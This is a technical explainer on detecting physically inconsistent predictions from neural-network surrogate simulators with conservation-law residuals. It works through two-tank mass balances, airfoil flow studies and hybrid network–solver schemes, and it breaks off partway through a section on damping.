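# Using conservation-law violations to detect physically inconsistent outputs from learned simulators in safety-critical control

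## What a conservation check measures

A learned simulator, also called a surrogate, is a neural network that predicts the state of a physical system in place of a program that solves the system's equations. Engineers usually train it on inputs and outputs from many runs of a conventional simulator, and it then approximates the simulator's answers in a small fraction of the time. Many recent learned simulators are neural operators, which map a whole input field (such as the temperature everywhere in a steel block) to a whole output field (the temperature everywhere a moment later). A single neural operator can cover many starting states and parameter settings, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

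A conservation law states that a quantity such as mass, energy or electric charge changes in a region only by what flows in or out or is produced there. A conventional solver computes its answer from these laws, but a learned simulator is trained on examples, and ordinary training does not force each output to obey them. A conservation check tests an output without needing the right answer, by substituting the output into the law and measuring what is left over, called the residual. The check raises an alarm when the residual is too large. Such checks matter most in safety-critical control, where equipment acts on a prediction before a person could look at it.

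### Where the simulator sits

A control system measures the plant (the real system under control), chooses an action, applies it and measures again. A learned simulator can be used at four points in this loop.

A planner needs a model to test its options. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky, 2026) describes a neural network model of a laser heating a steel plate, as in metal 3D printing, where the hottest point of the surface has to stay between 760 and 800 K. The controller proposes a sequence of laser powers, uses the network to predict the peak temperature five steps ahead, and adjusts the sequence until the prediction falls within that range. It then applies only the first power, takes a new measurement, and repeats the process. A conventional heat solver takes about 41 seconds to simulate 0.05 seconds of this heating, and the network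 is over a thousand times faster.

Two networks with nearly identical error on stored data behaved very differently once the controller relied on them, so good average accuracy did not make a network safe to use there. A network trained only on smooth laser paths underestimated the peak temperature by 91 K at a sharp corner, more than twice the width of the permitted window. Adding cornered paths to the training data cut that error to 1.4 K. Halilovic and colleagues explain that a controller can spend all its time in conditions that the test data hardly contain. They ran these trials on a simulated plate, but their explanation should hold for real plates too. One response to the problem is to check each prediction.

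A learned simulator can also replace the plant while a controller is learning by trial and error. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) trained controllers entirely inside learned models of a fluid heated from below. The models ran 25.6 times faster on average than a direct simulation of the flow, and all the controllers did much better than doing nothing or acting at random.

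The third use is virtual sensing, which means estimating quantities that no instrument measures. In a nuclear system, it may be impossible or too expensive to put sensors in the places of interest. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) describes neural operators that turn a few readings, such as the flow at an inlet, into full maps of flow, temperature and pressure. Monitoring systems need these maps within milliseconds to seconds, according to *Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields* (2026).

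Last, a safety filter between a controller and the machine it drives can use the simulator to check each proposed action. If an action fails the check, the filter switches to a backup controller. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the filter accepts an action only if the resulting state lies in an approved set. DreamAvoid, a system covered in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), samples several candidate movements for a robot, predicts the short-term consequences of each, and intervenes only during a critical phase. If the prediction is wrong, the filter can approve an unsafe action or reject a safe one.

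Conservation laws can't test the outputs of some simulators in these roles. The laser network returns only five peak temperatures, which aren't enough to calculate how much heat the plate holds, so its output can't be checked against an energy balance. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) makes the same point about robots. A forecast that contains both states and actions can be checked for consistency between them, a list of actions alone needs a separate predictor, and a plan in the network's internal code must first be decoded.

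### The balance, the residual and the error

Take two water tanks. Tank A holds 1000 kg and tank B holds 500 kg. For 10 seconds, 10 kg/s enters A, 6 kg/s passes from A to B, and 4 kg/s leaves B. Each tank obeys the same balance:

change in content = inflow − outflow + source

Nothing creates water inside a tank, so the source term is zero. Tank A gains 100 kg, loses 60 kg and ends at 1040 kg. Tank B gains 60 kg, loses 40 kg and ends at 520 kg.

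The balance holds equally for any small cell of a fluid, a plasma or a solid. Divide it by the cell's volume and by the length of the time step, let both shrink towards zero, and it becomes a differential equation:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot\mathbf{F} = s$$

Here $u$ is the amount of the quantity per unit volume, $\mathbf{F}$ is the flux (how much crosses a unit area per second, and in which direction), and $s$ is the rate of production per unit volume. The divergence $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{F}$ is the net outflow per unit volume. The law that a magnetic field has no divergence has the same form as this equation without the first and last terms, and it means that as much field enters any region as leaves it.

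Operators can apply the balance directly to a real plant. For tanks in water works, *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets the tank's cross-sectional area times the rate of change of its level equal to inflow minus outflow. The paper evaluates the balance over 5-second intervals, short enough for the flows to stay roughly constant.

A learned simulator predicts the two masses. The residual for a tank is the predicted change in its mass minus the change that the flows account for. The error is the predicted mass minus the true mass. A computer can calculate the residual immediately from the prediction, the starting masses and the flows, but not the error, because it does not have the true mass.

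A global check computes one balance for the whole system. Tanks A and B together start with 1500 kg, gain 100 kg and lose 40 kg, so they must end with 1560 kg. A prediction of 1040 kg in A and 500 kg in B adds up to 1540 kg, so it fails the check by 20 kg.

If tanks A and B hold 1040 kg and 520 kg, a prediction of 1060 kg and 500 kg passes a check on total mass, because both pairs add up to 1560 kg. Flow between the tanks leaves one and enters the other, so an error in that flow cancels from the total. A local check tests the balance in each cell, node or component separately, which requires the flows between them. If the simulator reports a transfer of 6 kg/s along with its masses, A is 20 kg over its balance and B is 20 kg under, so both local checks fail.

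But the simulator might report the same two masses with a transfer of 4 kg/s. Then A gains 100 kg and loses 40 kg, ending at exactly 1060 kg, while B gains 40 kg and loses 40 kg, staying at 500 kg. Both the global and local mass checks pass. The masses are as wrong as before, but the error in the reported flow now cancels their effect on the checks. Mass conservation gives two equations here, one per tank, while the simulator reports three numbers, so some combination of errors always leaves the residual unchanged. Undetectable errors of this kind also exist in far larger systems, including the flow of air over a wing.

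Catching this error takes a different law. A fuller tank has higher pressure at its outlet, so water leaves it faster. In the two-tank model in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019), which follows from Bernoulli's equation, the outflow is proportional to the square root of the level. Suppose the pipe out of A passes 6 kg/s when A holds 1020 kg, its average over the ten seconds. At the predicted average of 1030 kg, the pipe should pass 6.03 kg/s, so a reported flow of 4 kg/s is impossible.

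| Predicted masses, A and B | Reported transfer | Global residual | Residual in A | Residual in B | Flow-law residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1040 kg, 500 kg | none | −20 kg | no local check possible | no local check possible | no check possible |
| 1060 kg, 500 kg | 6 kg/s | 0 | +20 kg | −20 kg | about 0 |
| 1060 kg, 500 kg | 4 kg/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 kg/s |

Unlike the mass balance, the flow law relies on a coefficient that depends on the pipe and on how far the valve is open. This is a weakness because the coefficient must be measured and can drift.

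### Why a small residual does not guarantee a small error

The check misses the tank with the wrong transfer because there are too few equations to determine the answer. Even when the equations have a unique solution, a large error can leave a small residual. For example, x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have only the solution x = 1, y = 1. The guess x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by 0.0001, yet each value is off by 1. The two equations are nearly identical, so moving far along the line x + y = 2 barely changes the residual.

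Numerical analysts measure this with the condition number, roughly the largest factor by which a problem can magnify a relative residual into a relative error. For the pair above, it is about 40,000. *Condition Numbers*, a University of Illinois course text, explains that a small relative residual implies a small relative error only if the condition number is small. Similarly, for differential equations, the residual multiplied by a stability constant bounds the error. If that constant is unknown or very large, a small residual is weak evidence of a small error. *NeuroForge* (2026), a study of learned airflow simulators, gives the example of a smooth flow field close to the undisturbed wind, which can have a residual near zero and be entirely wrong.

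Predictions can also be close to the true path and still violate a conservation law. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict the motion of a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Its predictions were close to the true paths, but their energy, which should stay constant, varied 7,500 to 36,000 times more than in the reference data. This was a student course project with a single training run per condition, and the ratios exaggerate the problem because the reference energy hardly varied. For the pendulum, the predicted energy varied by about 0.02, while the energies of the sampled starting states spanned about 14. Whether that is a serious fault depends on what the prediction is for and how long it runs.

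### From a residual to an alarm

A runtime check tests each prediction before the controller uses it and consists of a residual, a norm, a threshold and a fallback.

The norm turns a list of residuals into one number. Adding the tank residuals of +20 kg and −20 kg gives zero, which repeats the global check, while taking the largest absolute value gives 20 kg. The choice of norm matters more as the system grows. If one cell in a grid of 10,000 is off by 20 kg and the rest have zero residual, the largest absolute value is still 20 kg, but the root mean square is 0.2 kg.

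A test by Or gives some reason not to combine every available measurement into that one number. Or took recorded motions of a robot that pushes an object and altered some of them on purpose. The scores compared each motion with other recordings or with a second learned model rather than with a physical law, but the arithmetic of combining them is the same. The best single score ranked an altered motion above a normal one 98.2 percent of the time. Taking the largest of several scores lowered this to 95.7 percent, since an extra score can raise the number for a normal motion more than for an altered one. A score based on positions alone reached only 59.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. Two of the six kinds of alteration changed only the robot's commands, which left the recorded positions unchanged.

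The threshold is the value above which the check raises an alarm. It cannot be zero, because even a conventional solver's answer leaves a nonzero residual, called the residual floor, on the check's grid and equations, and instruments add their own discrepancy. For example, a meter that reads 1 percent high on the inflow to A puts the balance out by 1 kg after ten seconds. The threshold can be set from experience by scoring 600 normal motions and taking the 571st smallest score, so that 29 of the 600 would have raised an alarm. The discussion of fusion plasma covers more careful ways of choosing it.

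A false alarm occurs when the check rejects a prediction that was accurate enough to act on, and a miss occurs when it accepts one that was not. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. The prediction with the hidden 4 kg/s transfer is a miss at every threshold because its mass residual is exactly zero.

The fallback is what the system does after an alarm, such as running a conventional solver or handing over to a simpler controller. It has to be fast enough for the control task. The heat solver in the laser study takes about 103 milliseconds per time step, but the laser controller must decide every 0.125 milliseconds, so that solver could not serve as the fallback. Another reason Or separates the alarm from the decision is that the absence of an alarm does not certify that an action is safe.

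### Checking the equations and checking the plant

Suppose someone has shut the outflow valve on tank B, but the control system still lists it as passing 4 kg/s. Over the ten seconds, B gains 60 kg, loses nothing and ends at 560 kg. The learned simulator receives the listed flows and predicts 1040 kg in A and 520 kg in B. This prediction is correct for the listed flows, and a conventional solver would make it too. It passes the global check, both local checks and the flow law. Only a reading from the plant, such as a level gauge on B or a flow meter on its outlet, can show that something is wrong.

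Checking whether a prediction obeys the stated equations is separate from checking whether those equations and the inputs describe the plant. Engineers who test conventional simulation codes have long called the first verification and the second validation. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) defines verification as checking the solution against the mathematical model and validation as checking it against experimental data. A conservation check is a form of verification. Oberkampf and colleagues also warn that several errors can cancel and make a wrong model look validated, which is the validation counterpart of the hidden transfer.

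Residual and error are easy to confuse. The code in a University of Illinois course notebook solves ten linear equations and prints a residual of less than a trillionth but an error of about 26. The error is large because the code computes the right-hand side from one matrix, then squares the matrix twice before solving, so the "true" answer belongs to a different set of equations. The notebook attributes the gap to a condition number of 141,885, but with that residual, a condition number of that size allows a relative error of only about one part in a hundred million. The residual is tiny because the solver solved the equations it was given almost perfectly, and it cannot show that they were the wrong equations.

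Comparing the model with the plant is an old method for finding leaks. *Cyclic Stochastic Optimization* (2017) applies it to three connected tanks, where a leaky tank cannot be identified from the levels alone. It predicts the next levels from a model without leaks and raises an alarm when the measured levels fall outside a confidence interval. In the two-tank case, the gauge on B would read 560 kg against a prediction of 520 kg. The comparison does not show whether the valve, the gauge or the simulator is at fault. Adding a conservation check narrows the search somewhat, since a prediction that fails its own balance points to the simulator.

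The plant-side check also depends on where the instruments are. Nijsse and colleagues applied balances of this kind, together with rules such as "a stopped pump passes no water", to recorded data from water systems. The rules rejected none of 25 batches of untampered data from two physical test plants and one simulated network. But of 35 recorded attacks on one of the plants, a set of five rules detected 12 and a set of nine detected 20. A balance works only where the plant meters the flows, so it misses attacks on unmetered stages, and it also misses attacks small enough to pass for normal noise.

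Readings can also be wrong, as they were at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, in an accident that involved no learned simulator. Operators were refilling a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance, with the outflow valve shut. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that at 10:10 a.m. 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, and a faulty flow reading put the outflow at 4,100 barrels a day when it was probably zero. The level reading was also wrong. It fell from 97 percent of its range to 78 percent over about three hours, which the operator took as normal for a tower that was warming up. Sixteen minutes before the explosions, it showed a level of about 8 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet. The tower overflowed, and the explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180.

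Even with the false flow reading, inflow exceeded outflow by 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour, which is hard to reconcile with a level reading that kept falling. Nobody calculated the difference. The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and computed no material balance, and the startup procedure did not include calculating one. A balance would have given the operator a reason to distrust the level reading while there was still time to stop the feed, although it would not have identified which instrument had failed.

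## Airflow over wings: the residual finds bad predictions but cannot repair them

The balances that hold for water in a tank also hold for air passing a wing, although a flow field has thousands of cells instead of two. Air pushes harder on the wing's lower surface than on its upper one, which produces lift. Drag comes from friction along the skin and from the pressure difference between front and back. Lift grows as the wing tilts further into the wind, until the flow separates from the upper surface and the wing stalls. A conventional solver needs about 25 minutes on 16 processor cores to compute the flow around one airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) at one wind speed and angle.

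In *NeuroForge*, Ali Jabbary and Kasra Ghanavati used networks that make the same prediction in seconds and tested whether a conservation check can separate the good predictions from the bad ones. The predictions were meant for wing design, where engineers compare many shapes, and no controller acted on them. The networks learned from AirfRANS, a public collection of simulated flows. Its documentation, *Dataset*, lists 1,000 simulations at angles from −5 to 15 degrees and Reynolds numbers (the ratio of the air's inertia to its internal friction) of 2 to 6 million. The networks trained on 800 of these simulations, and the other 200 were used for testing.

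For each cell of a 128 by 128 grid, the check needs four predicted values: the horizontal velocity $u$, the vertical velocity $v$, the pressure $p$ (divided by density) and the eddy viscosity $\nu_t$. The last of these stands for turbulence. Turbulent air contains eddies too small and too quick to simulate one by one, so engineers often solve for the time-averaged flow and treat the mixing by eddies as extra viscosity. The result is the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations, or RANS. The program substitutes the four predicted fields into them and records what is left over:

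$$r_c = \partial_x u + \partial_y v$$

$$r_x = (u\,\partial_x + v\,\partial_y)\,u + \partial_x p - (\nu + \nu_t)\nabla^2 u$$

Here $\partial_x$ and $\partial_y$ are rates of change in the horizontal and vertical directions. The first equation is conservation of mass for air of constant density, so as much air must leave a cell as enters it. The second is conservation of momentum, so air speeds up or slows down only because of pressure differences and friction. A third equation, $r_y$, is the equivalent of $r_x$ for vertical motion. The air's own viscosity is $\nu$, and $\nu_t$ is on average about five times larger. The program estimates each derivative from the differences between neighbouring cells, combines the three residuals into one magnitude per cell, and averages over the field to get one score per prediction.

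### Ranking predictions by their residual

The rank correlation between residual and true error measures how similarly the two order the 200 test cases. It is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. On Transolver, the most accurate of the networks whose accuracy Jabbary and Ghanavati report, the correlation averaged 0.61 over five training runs, with a range of 0.51 to 0.67. It was 0.40 for a weaker network that works on the grid itself and 0.85 for a third type, which passes messages between neighbouring points. The 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because that network's errors varied widely from case to case, and widely spread errors are easier to rank.

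A user mostly wants to know whether the check catches the worst predictions. When one of the 20 worst predictions was paired at random with one of the other 180, the worse one had the higher residual 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This corresponds to an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.87. AUROC is also the measure that Or used for altered robot motions.

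Jabbary and Ghanavati then rejected the 20 predictions with the highest residuals and measured the average error of the rest. For comparison, they rejected the 20 with the largest true errors, which gives the largest reduction in average error that any score could achieve. Rejecting by residual achieved about 67 percent of that reduction.

Disagreement between networks is a second warning sign. When five copies of a network, trained from different random starting points, make different predictions, at least some of them must be wrong. Disagreement alone did slightly better than the residual, with an AUROC of 0.89. Ranking the cases by both together gave 0.905 and about 91 percent of the best possible reduction in error. The two probably complement each other because networks trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong answer, and the residual does not depend on that data. Rejecting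 a tenth of the predictions by the combined score cut the average error only from 0.40 to 0.35 percent, because the predictions were already good.

Computing the residual takes 1.1 milliseconds on one processor thread, while predicting and correcting the flow takes 3.8 seconds on a graphics card. Running five networks takes 10.1 seconds. Smaller groups of networks took less time without worsening the ranking, and even pairs reached a combined AUROC of at least 0.905.

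These figures come from test cases that resemble the training data, but a check matters most on cases that don't, where uncertainty estimates can fail. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of learned simulators for computer-aided engineering, describes two such estimates on AirfRANS, both scaled to match the errors on familiar cases. At angles of attack outside the training range, both became overconfident because the errors grew faster than the estimates.

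At unseen angles, the residual's results were mixed. The correlation for the weaker grid network fell from 0.40 to 0.31, but it was 0.75 when a second network had first corrected the prediction. The correlation was 0.77 on a separate dataset of slow, smooth flow around circles, squares and rhombi, where there is no turbulence to approximate. Jabbary and Ghanavati also tested a cylinder on a network trained only on airfoils. The predicted flow was visibly wrong, and its residual far from the body, after scaling for wind speed, was about seven times that of a typical airfoil.

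The residual is much worse at showing where in a flow the error lies. Cell by cell, its rank correlation with the error was only 0.17, and averaging over patches of 16 by 16 cells raised this to 0.32. Residual maps show a bright ring around the body even for good predictions. The residual is therefore useful for rejecting a whole prediction, but it is at best a rough guide to which part to distrust.

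### The residual floor

Call the reference solution $u^*$, the prediction $\hat{u}$ and the error $e = \hat{u} - u^*$. Let $R$ stand for the whole calculation that turns a field into its residuals. For small errors, $R$ responds almost in proportion, so

$$R(\hat{u}) \approx r^* + L e$$

The first term, $r^* = R(u^*)$, is the residual of the reference solution, or the residual floor. The second term is the effect of the prediction error on the residual. Each entry of the matrix $L$ gives the change in one residual when one predicted value changes slightly.

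Suppose there is only one predicted value and one residual, with $r^* = 0.2$ and $L = 1$.

| Error | Residual | Score (size of the residual) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| +2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The perfect prediction scores 0.2, the same as one with an error of −0.4, and a prediction with an error of −0.2 scores best. The predictions with large errors still get by far the largest scores, so the residual can be good at picking out bad predictions but useless for comparing good ones.

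The floor is well above zero for the airfoils, with the reference solutions averaging a residual of 0.19 across the 200 test cases. These solutions come from meshes of 160,000 to 200,000 points, but the check transfers them to 16,384 equal cells, which are too coarse for the thin layer of slow air along the wing. The check also leaves out a term for how eddy viscosity varies from place to place.

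A uniform wind that blows straight through the wing as if it were not there scores exactly zero, because nothing differs between neighbouring cells and every derivative vanishes. Predictions that are too smooth benefit in the same way. One of the weaker networks blurred the flow, and its predictions scored below the reference solution in 160 of 200 cases. (Bland predictions can also score well on power grids.)

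Jabbary and Ghanavati worked out that adding a penalty for air that slides along the wing does not help, whatever its weight. Real air sticks to the surface, but the grid is so coarse that even the reference solution has moving air in the cells next to the wing. By their measure, it breaks this rule more than the uniform wind does. An alarm with a lower limit as well as an upper one would catch the uniform wind, though a mildly blurred prediction would probably still get through.

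Because of the floor, multiplying the residual by a stability constant does not bound the error. That bound holds only if the true solution has a residual of zero, as in the charge-conserving model of heart ablation discussed later. Jabbary and Ghanavati therefore used the residual only to rank predictions. They set their error bands by conformal prediction, a method explained in the discussion of fusion plasma.

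### Using the residual to correct a prediction

Even if a high residual marks a bad prediction, adjusting the prediction until the residual falls can increase the prediction's error. In the one-number example, this would move a perfect prediction to an error of −0.2. The error is larger when $L$ is smaller, and with $L = 0.1$ the residual reaches zero at an error of −2.

Jabbary and Ghanavati trained a second network, a corrector, on reference solutions to adjust a prediction over repeated passes. In three passes, the mean squared error in horizontal velocity fell from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54. The first prediction was smoother than the reference, so moving it towards the reference had to raise its residual. That explains a rise to about 0.19, the average for reference solutions. The rest probably comes from small-scale roughness that the corrector added, which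 the derivatives in the residual amplify. After 15 passes, the residual was 0.62 and the error had risen again to 2.57. These results come from a single trained network.

Adding the residual to the training objective gave mixed results. Training the weaker grid network without the residual term cut its squared error in horizontal velocity by 43 percent but doubled its error in surface pressure. Feeding the residual to the corrector as an extra input did not help. In all five training runs on the strongest network, a corrector that received zeros in place of the residual did slightly better.

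Using the residual as a gate on a learned corrector worked better. The corrector proposes a change, and the program accepts it only if the residual does not rise. Otherwise it halves the change and tries again, up to four times. In 600 trials on the strongest network, the gate accepted the full change about half the time, a reduced change in nearly all the other trials, and no change in one. The accepted change lowered the true error in 89 percent of trials, with a median reduction of 5.8 percent. This method avoids the problem with minimising the residual because the corrector, which was trained on true solutions, sets the direction of the change, and the gate only limits its size. These reductions are relative to the uncorrected prediction, however. The same corrector without a gate cut the squared errors by 8 to 25 percent, so most of the improvement comes from the corrector.

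Tang, Lei and Zhang (2026), in *Residual-Guided Multi-Step Conditional Generation for Fast Airfoil Flow Field Prediction*, used the residual similarly for wings moving at close to the speed of sound. Their program computes the residual near the surface, keeps the half of the cells with the lowest values, and uses a network to predict the other half again from those. Another network then redoes the prediction around shocks, the abrupt pressure jumps that form at these speeds. If the total residual rises after a round, the program discards that round and stops. On airfoil shapes unlike those in training, this cut the lift error by 59 percent and the drag error by 41 percent, and took a quarter of a second longer. Tang and colleagues did not compare their method with a version that picks the cells at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the residual.

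Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*, used the residual more successfully, as an input. Their network receives a map of the residual at each correction step, and it was the most accurate method in most of their tests, by up to a factor of ten on a turbulent flow. This worked better than in the airfoil study plausibly because Jiang and colleagues assume that the true solution has a residual close to zero, so the residual reflects the error alone. In the airfoil study, the residual mixes the error with a floor of similar size. In both studies, the residual was a poor target. Jiang and colleagues trained their network to reduce the error, and adding a residual term to the training did not improve accuracy. They also prove that a large condition number makes the residual an unreliable target even without a floor.

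Minimising the residual does work under stricter conditions. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from a network's prediction and refine it with a conventional solver. The solver computes each correction by solving a linearised version of its equations, and stops when the residual reaches a hundred-millionth of the value for a uniform wind. The uniform wind has a large residual here because the solver's equations include the conditions at the wing's surface. They also include an equation for the turbulence. The reference solutions come from the same solver, so their residual is practically zero.

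Across 16,399 flows, the median squared error fell by a factor of about 2.5 million. The solver reached its target within 12 seconds in 97 percent of cases. In a matched set of 200 flows, it took a median of 1.8 seconds when started from the network's prediction and 10.1 seconds when started from a uniform wind. Even here, the residual was a poor indicator of the starting error, since two kinds of starting field with similar residuals had median squared errors that differed by a factor of about 40.

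Such a solver could be the fallback for a rejected prediction, but the fallback in *NeuroForge* is a placeholder that only reports which region a solver should recompute. A few seconds is fast enough for a designer but far too slow for a controller like the laser's.

### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

The airfoil check computes three residuals in each cell from four predicted values, so some combinations of errors cancel out, as with the two tanks. These errors satisfy $Le = 0$ and form the null space of $L$. Reducing the residual cannot remove them.

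The simplest is a uniform shift in pressure. The equations contain only differences in pressure, so adding the same amount everywhere does not affect them. It does not change lift or drag either, because the extra pressure pushes equally on all sides of the wing. The shift would matter for a controller that compares the predicted pressure with a sensor reading on the wing, or for an engineer who needs the load on a panel with air at a different pressure behind it.

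Errors in the eddy viscosity are more dangerous. In the momentum equations, $\nu_t$ multiplies $\nabla^2 u$, which measures how sharply the velocity profile bends. Where the profile is straight, $\nu_t$ can take any value without affecting the residual. Elsewhere, an error in $\nu_t$ can offset the effect of a velocity or pressure error on the residual.

This matters for stall because eddies carry fast air down to the slow air near the surface, which helps the flow stay attached. Griffin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the onset of airfoil stall in transitional and turbulent flows*, lowered one coefficient of a standard turbulence model from 0.31 to 0.275, only in places where pressure rises steeply along the surface. On a wind-turbine airfoil at 14 degrees, this moved the separation point from 59 percent to 49 percent of the way from the leading edge to the trailing edge. A network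 could therefore predict too much eddy viscosity together with a flow that stays attached. These errors would be consistent with each other, like the wrong tank masses and the wrong transfer, so the check could pass while the real wing stalls.

A conventional solver computes the eddy viscosity from additional equations that the check leaves out. Adding them to the check would close much of this gap, and Lei and colleagues' residual already includes one. The gap also depends on the network. The weaker grid network reproduced 99.6 percent of the variation in eddy viscosity, while the message-passing network reproduced only about 70 percent.

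The check also ignores the cells that touch the wing. A finite difference there would reach across the surface into the solid and give a false value, so the program sets the residual to zero. At these Reynolds numbers, the boundary layer, where friction drag arises and separation begins, is thinner than one cell, so it lies entirely within the ignored cells.

Jabbary and Ghanavati calculated lift and drag from the predicted fields using a momentum balance around the outer edge of the grid. The median error was under 4 percent for lift but about 2.7 times the true value for drag. The same method applied to the reference fields gave a drag error of 23 percent. Drag is a small force that depends on details near the wing and in its wake, and a low average residual is weak evidence that the prediction is accurate in either place.

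Some airflow networks, like the laser network, don't output enough to check. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, tested a network that predicts only the pressure on a vehicle's surface. Much of its speed comes from skipping the surrounding air, but the equations can't be checked without the air's velocities. Tang and colleagues' airfoil network predicts just two layers of cells along the surface, which is enough for the program to compute a residual there.

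### Errors in the reference solutions

Every error so far is a difference from a conventional solver's answer, and the solver has errors of its own. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (Patel, 2026) showed that networks copy them. Patel trained identical networks on a simple wave that should travel without changing shape, using data from two solvers with different flaws. One solver weakens short waves, leaving them with an average of 39.5 percent of their height after a single step, and the network trained on its data also left them with 39.5 percent. The other solver preserves the height of short waves but makes them lag, and its network made them lag by the same amount. Each network matched its test data closely because that data came from the same solver as its training data and contained the same flaw.

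For wings, the turbulence model is another source of error. Griffin and colleagues compared the standard model with wind-tunnel measurements and found that it generally predicts separation too late, and so too much lift once the wing has begun to stall. On a wind-turbine rotor at the onset of stall, it overestimated the thrust by 4.8 percent. A network trained on such a model would reproduce both the late stall and the eddy viscosity that causes it. Because the two are consistent with each other, the check would not detect the error.

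AirfRANS (*Introduction*) compares its simulation setup with experiments at NASA's Langley Research Center for only two airfoil shapes. For any other shape, a model could predict stall too late and still match the reference data and pass the check. Only a measurement on the wing itself would reveal the error.

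## Long simulations with a conventional solver on standby

A planner may need hundreds of predictions in a row, while a wing designer needs one per shape. The network predicts the state a moment ahead, takes that prediction as its next input, and repeats. Each step adds its own error to those carried over from earlier steps, so a bias of 0.01 percent per step grows to about 10 percent after 1,000 steps. Accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to how a long simulation will turn out. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) ran fourteen networks, from two families with different training data, inside a simulation of a collapsing star. Within each family, the error on single steps did not reliably predict how long the simulation ran before it crashed.

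*ANCHOR* (Roy, Nayak and Goswami, 2025) runs the simulation with a neural operator and uses the residual to decide when a conventional solver should take over.

### The score and the switch

After each network step, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the residual, which is the difference between the predicted rate of change and the rate that the equation gives for the predicted state. It divides the size of this residual by the size of the state to get $\hat r$.
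2. It updates a running average, $\eta = a\,\hat r + (1-a)\,\eta_{\text{previous}}$, where $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1.
3. It compares $\eta$ with a threshold that falls as the simulation proceeds.
4. If $\eta$ is above the threshold, the solver continues from the network's latest state for a fixed number of steps, such as ten. Then the network resumes.

The division in the first step matters because the test systems are dissipative, meaning that friction, diffusion or a similar process damps disturbances. As the solution shrinks, the residual shrinks too, even if the prediction's relative error is growing.

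The score uses a running average because a residual measures only the error that the current step adds. The error in the state is the sum of what all the earlier steps added, minus whatever has since died out, and a running average can track that sum. Roy and colleagues used values of $a$ from 0.1 down to 0.001, which give a memory of roughly 10 to 1,000 steps.

The threshold for starting the solver is $u_{\max}\,e^{-u_{\max}}\,e^{-\gamma t}$, where $u_{\max}$ is the largest value in the starting state, $t$ is the simulated time and $\gamma$ sets how fast the threshold falls. In a test on the Burgers equation, a fixed threshold started the solver too late, and the error peaked higher than with the falling threshold. The formula is a rule of thumb. The starting threshold is 0.37 for a field with a peak of 1 and 0.0005 for a field with a peak of 10, so a change of units alone can alter how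 often the solver runs.

### Accuracy and time saved

Roy and colleagues tested the method on six equations. The networks had trained on only the first third to two-thirds of each simulated period. These are the computing times for one example of each equation:

| Equation | What it describes | Solver alone | Network alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, one dimension | a wave that steepens while friction smooths it | 0.15 s | 0.05 s | 0.22 s |
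| Burgers, two dimensions | the same on a plane | 7.9 s | 0.14 s | 4.8 s |
| Allen–Cahn | two phases separating in an alloy | 3.2 s | 0.08 s | 1.0 s |
| Cahn–Hilliard | phase separation with a fixed total of each material | 12.4 s | 0.38 s | 8.9 s |
| Navier–Stokes, two dimensions | swirling flow of a viscous fluid | 1,488 s | 0.90 s | 817 s |
| Heat conduction, three dimensions | heat spreading through a solid | 2.7 s | 0.18 s | 1.1 s |

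The combination was 1.4 to 3.1 times as fast as the solver in five of the six cases. On Navier–Stokes, the network needs less than a second for the whole period, so nearly all of the combination's 817 seconds must be solver time, and the solver still did roughly half of the simulation. On the one-dimensional Burgers equation, the combination was slower than the solver. It took longer than a full solver run, a full network run and computing the score together (0.21 seconds), so part of the time must go into the handovers.

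The peak error was typically 30 to 70 percent lower than with the network alone, but on the Allen–Cahn equation the error had already reached about 15 percent by the first switch to the solver. The solver kept the error within limits when the network predicted the rate of change and an ordinary time-stepping formula computed the next state from it. When the network predicted the next state directly, the solver's steps lowered the error but did not stop it from growing.

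Roy and colleagues compared three scores with the true error over time on one case of the one-dimensional Burgers equation. The correlation was 0.997 for the running average, 0.910 for the normalised residual and 0.744 for the raw residual. Both residuals fell at first, while the true error rose.

The correlation of 0.997 shows that the score rises with the error within one simulation, but not that the score distinguishes large errors from small ones. The running average starts near zero and climbs towards the current residual even if the residual never changes. With $a = 0.01$ and a constant residual, it reaches 64 percent of that residual after 100 steps. A simple step counter would also correlate closely with an error that grows steadily. A smaller $a$ makes the average behave more like a counter, and in most of the tests it also raised the correlation. Comparing the method with a solver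 that runs at fixed intervals would test the score more directly.

### Why damping limits the error

The solver has no access to the true state either, so it starts from the network's latest prediction and inherits its errors. Those errors shrink only if the physical system damps disturbances. Roy and colleagues analysed this for heat spreading around a ring.

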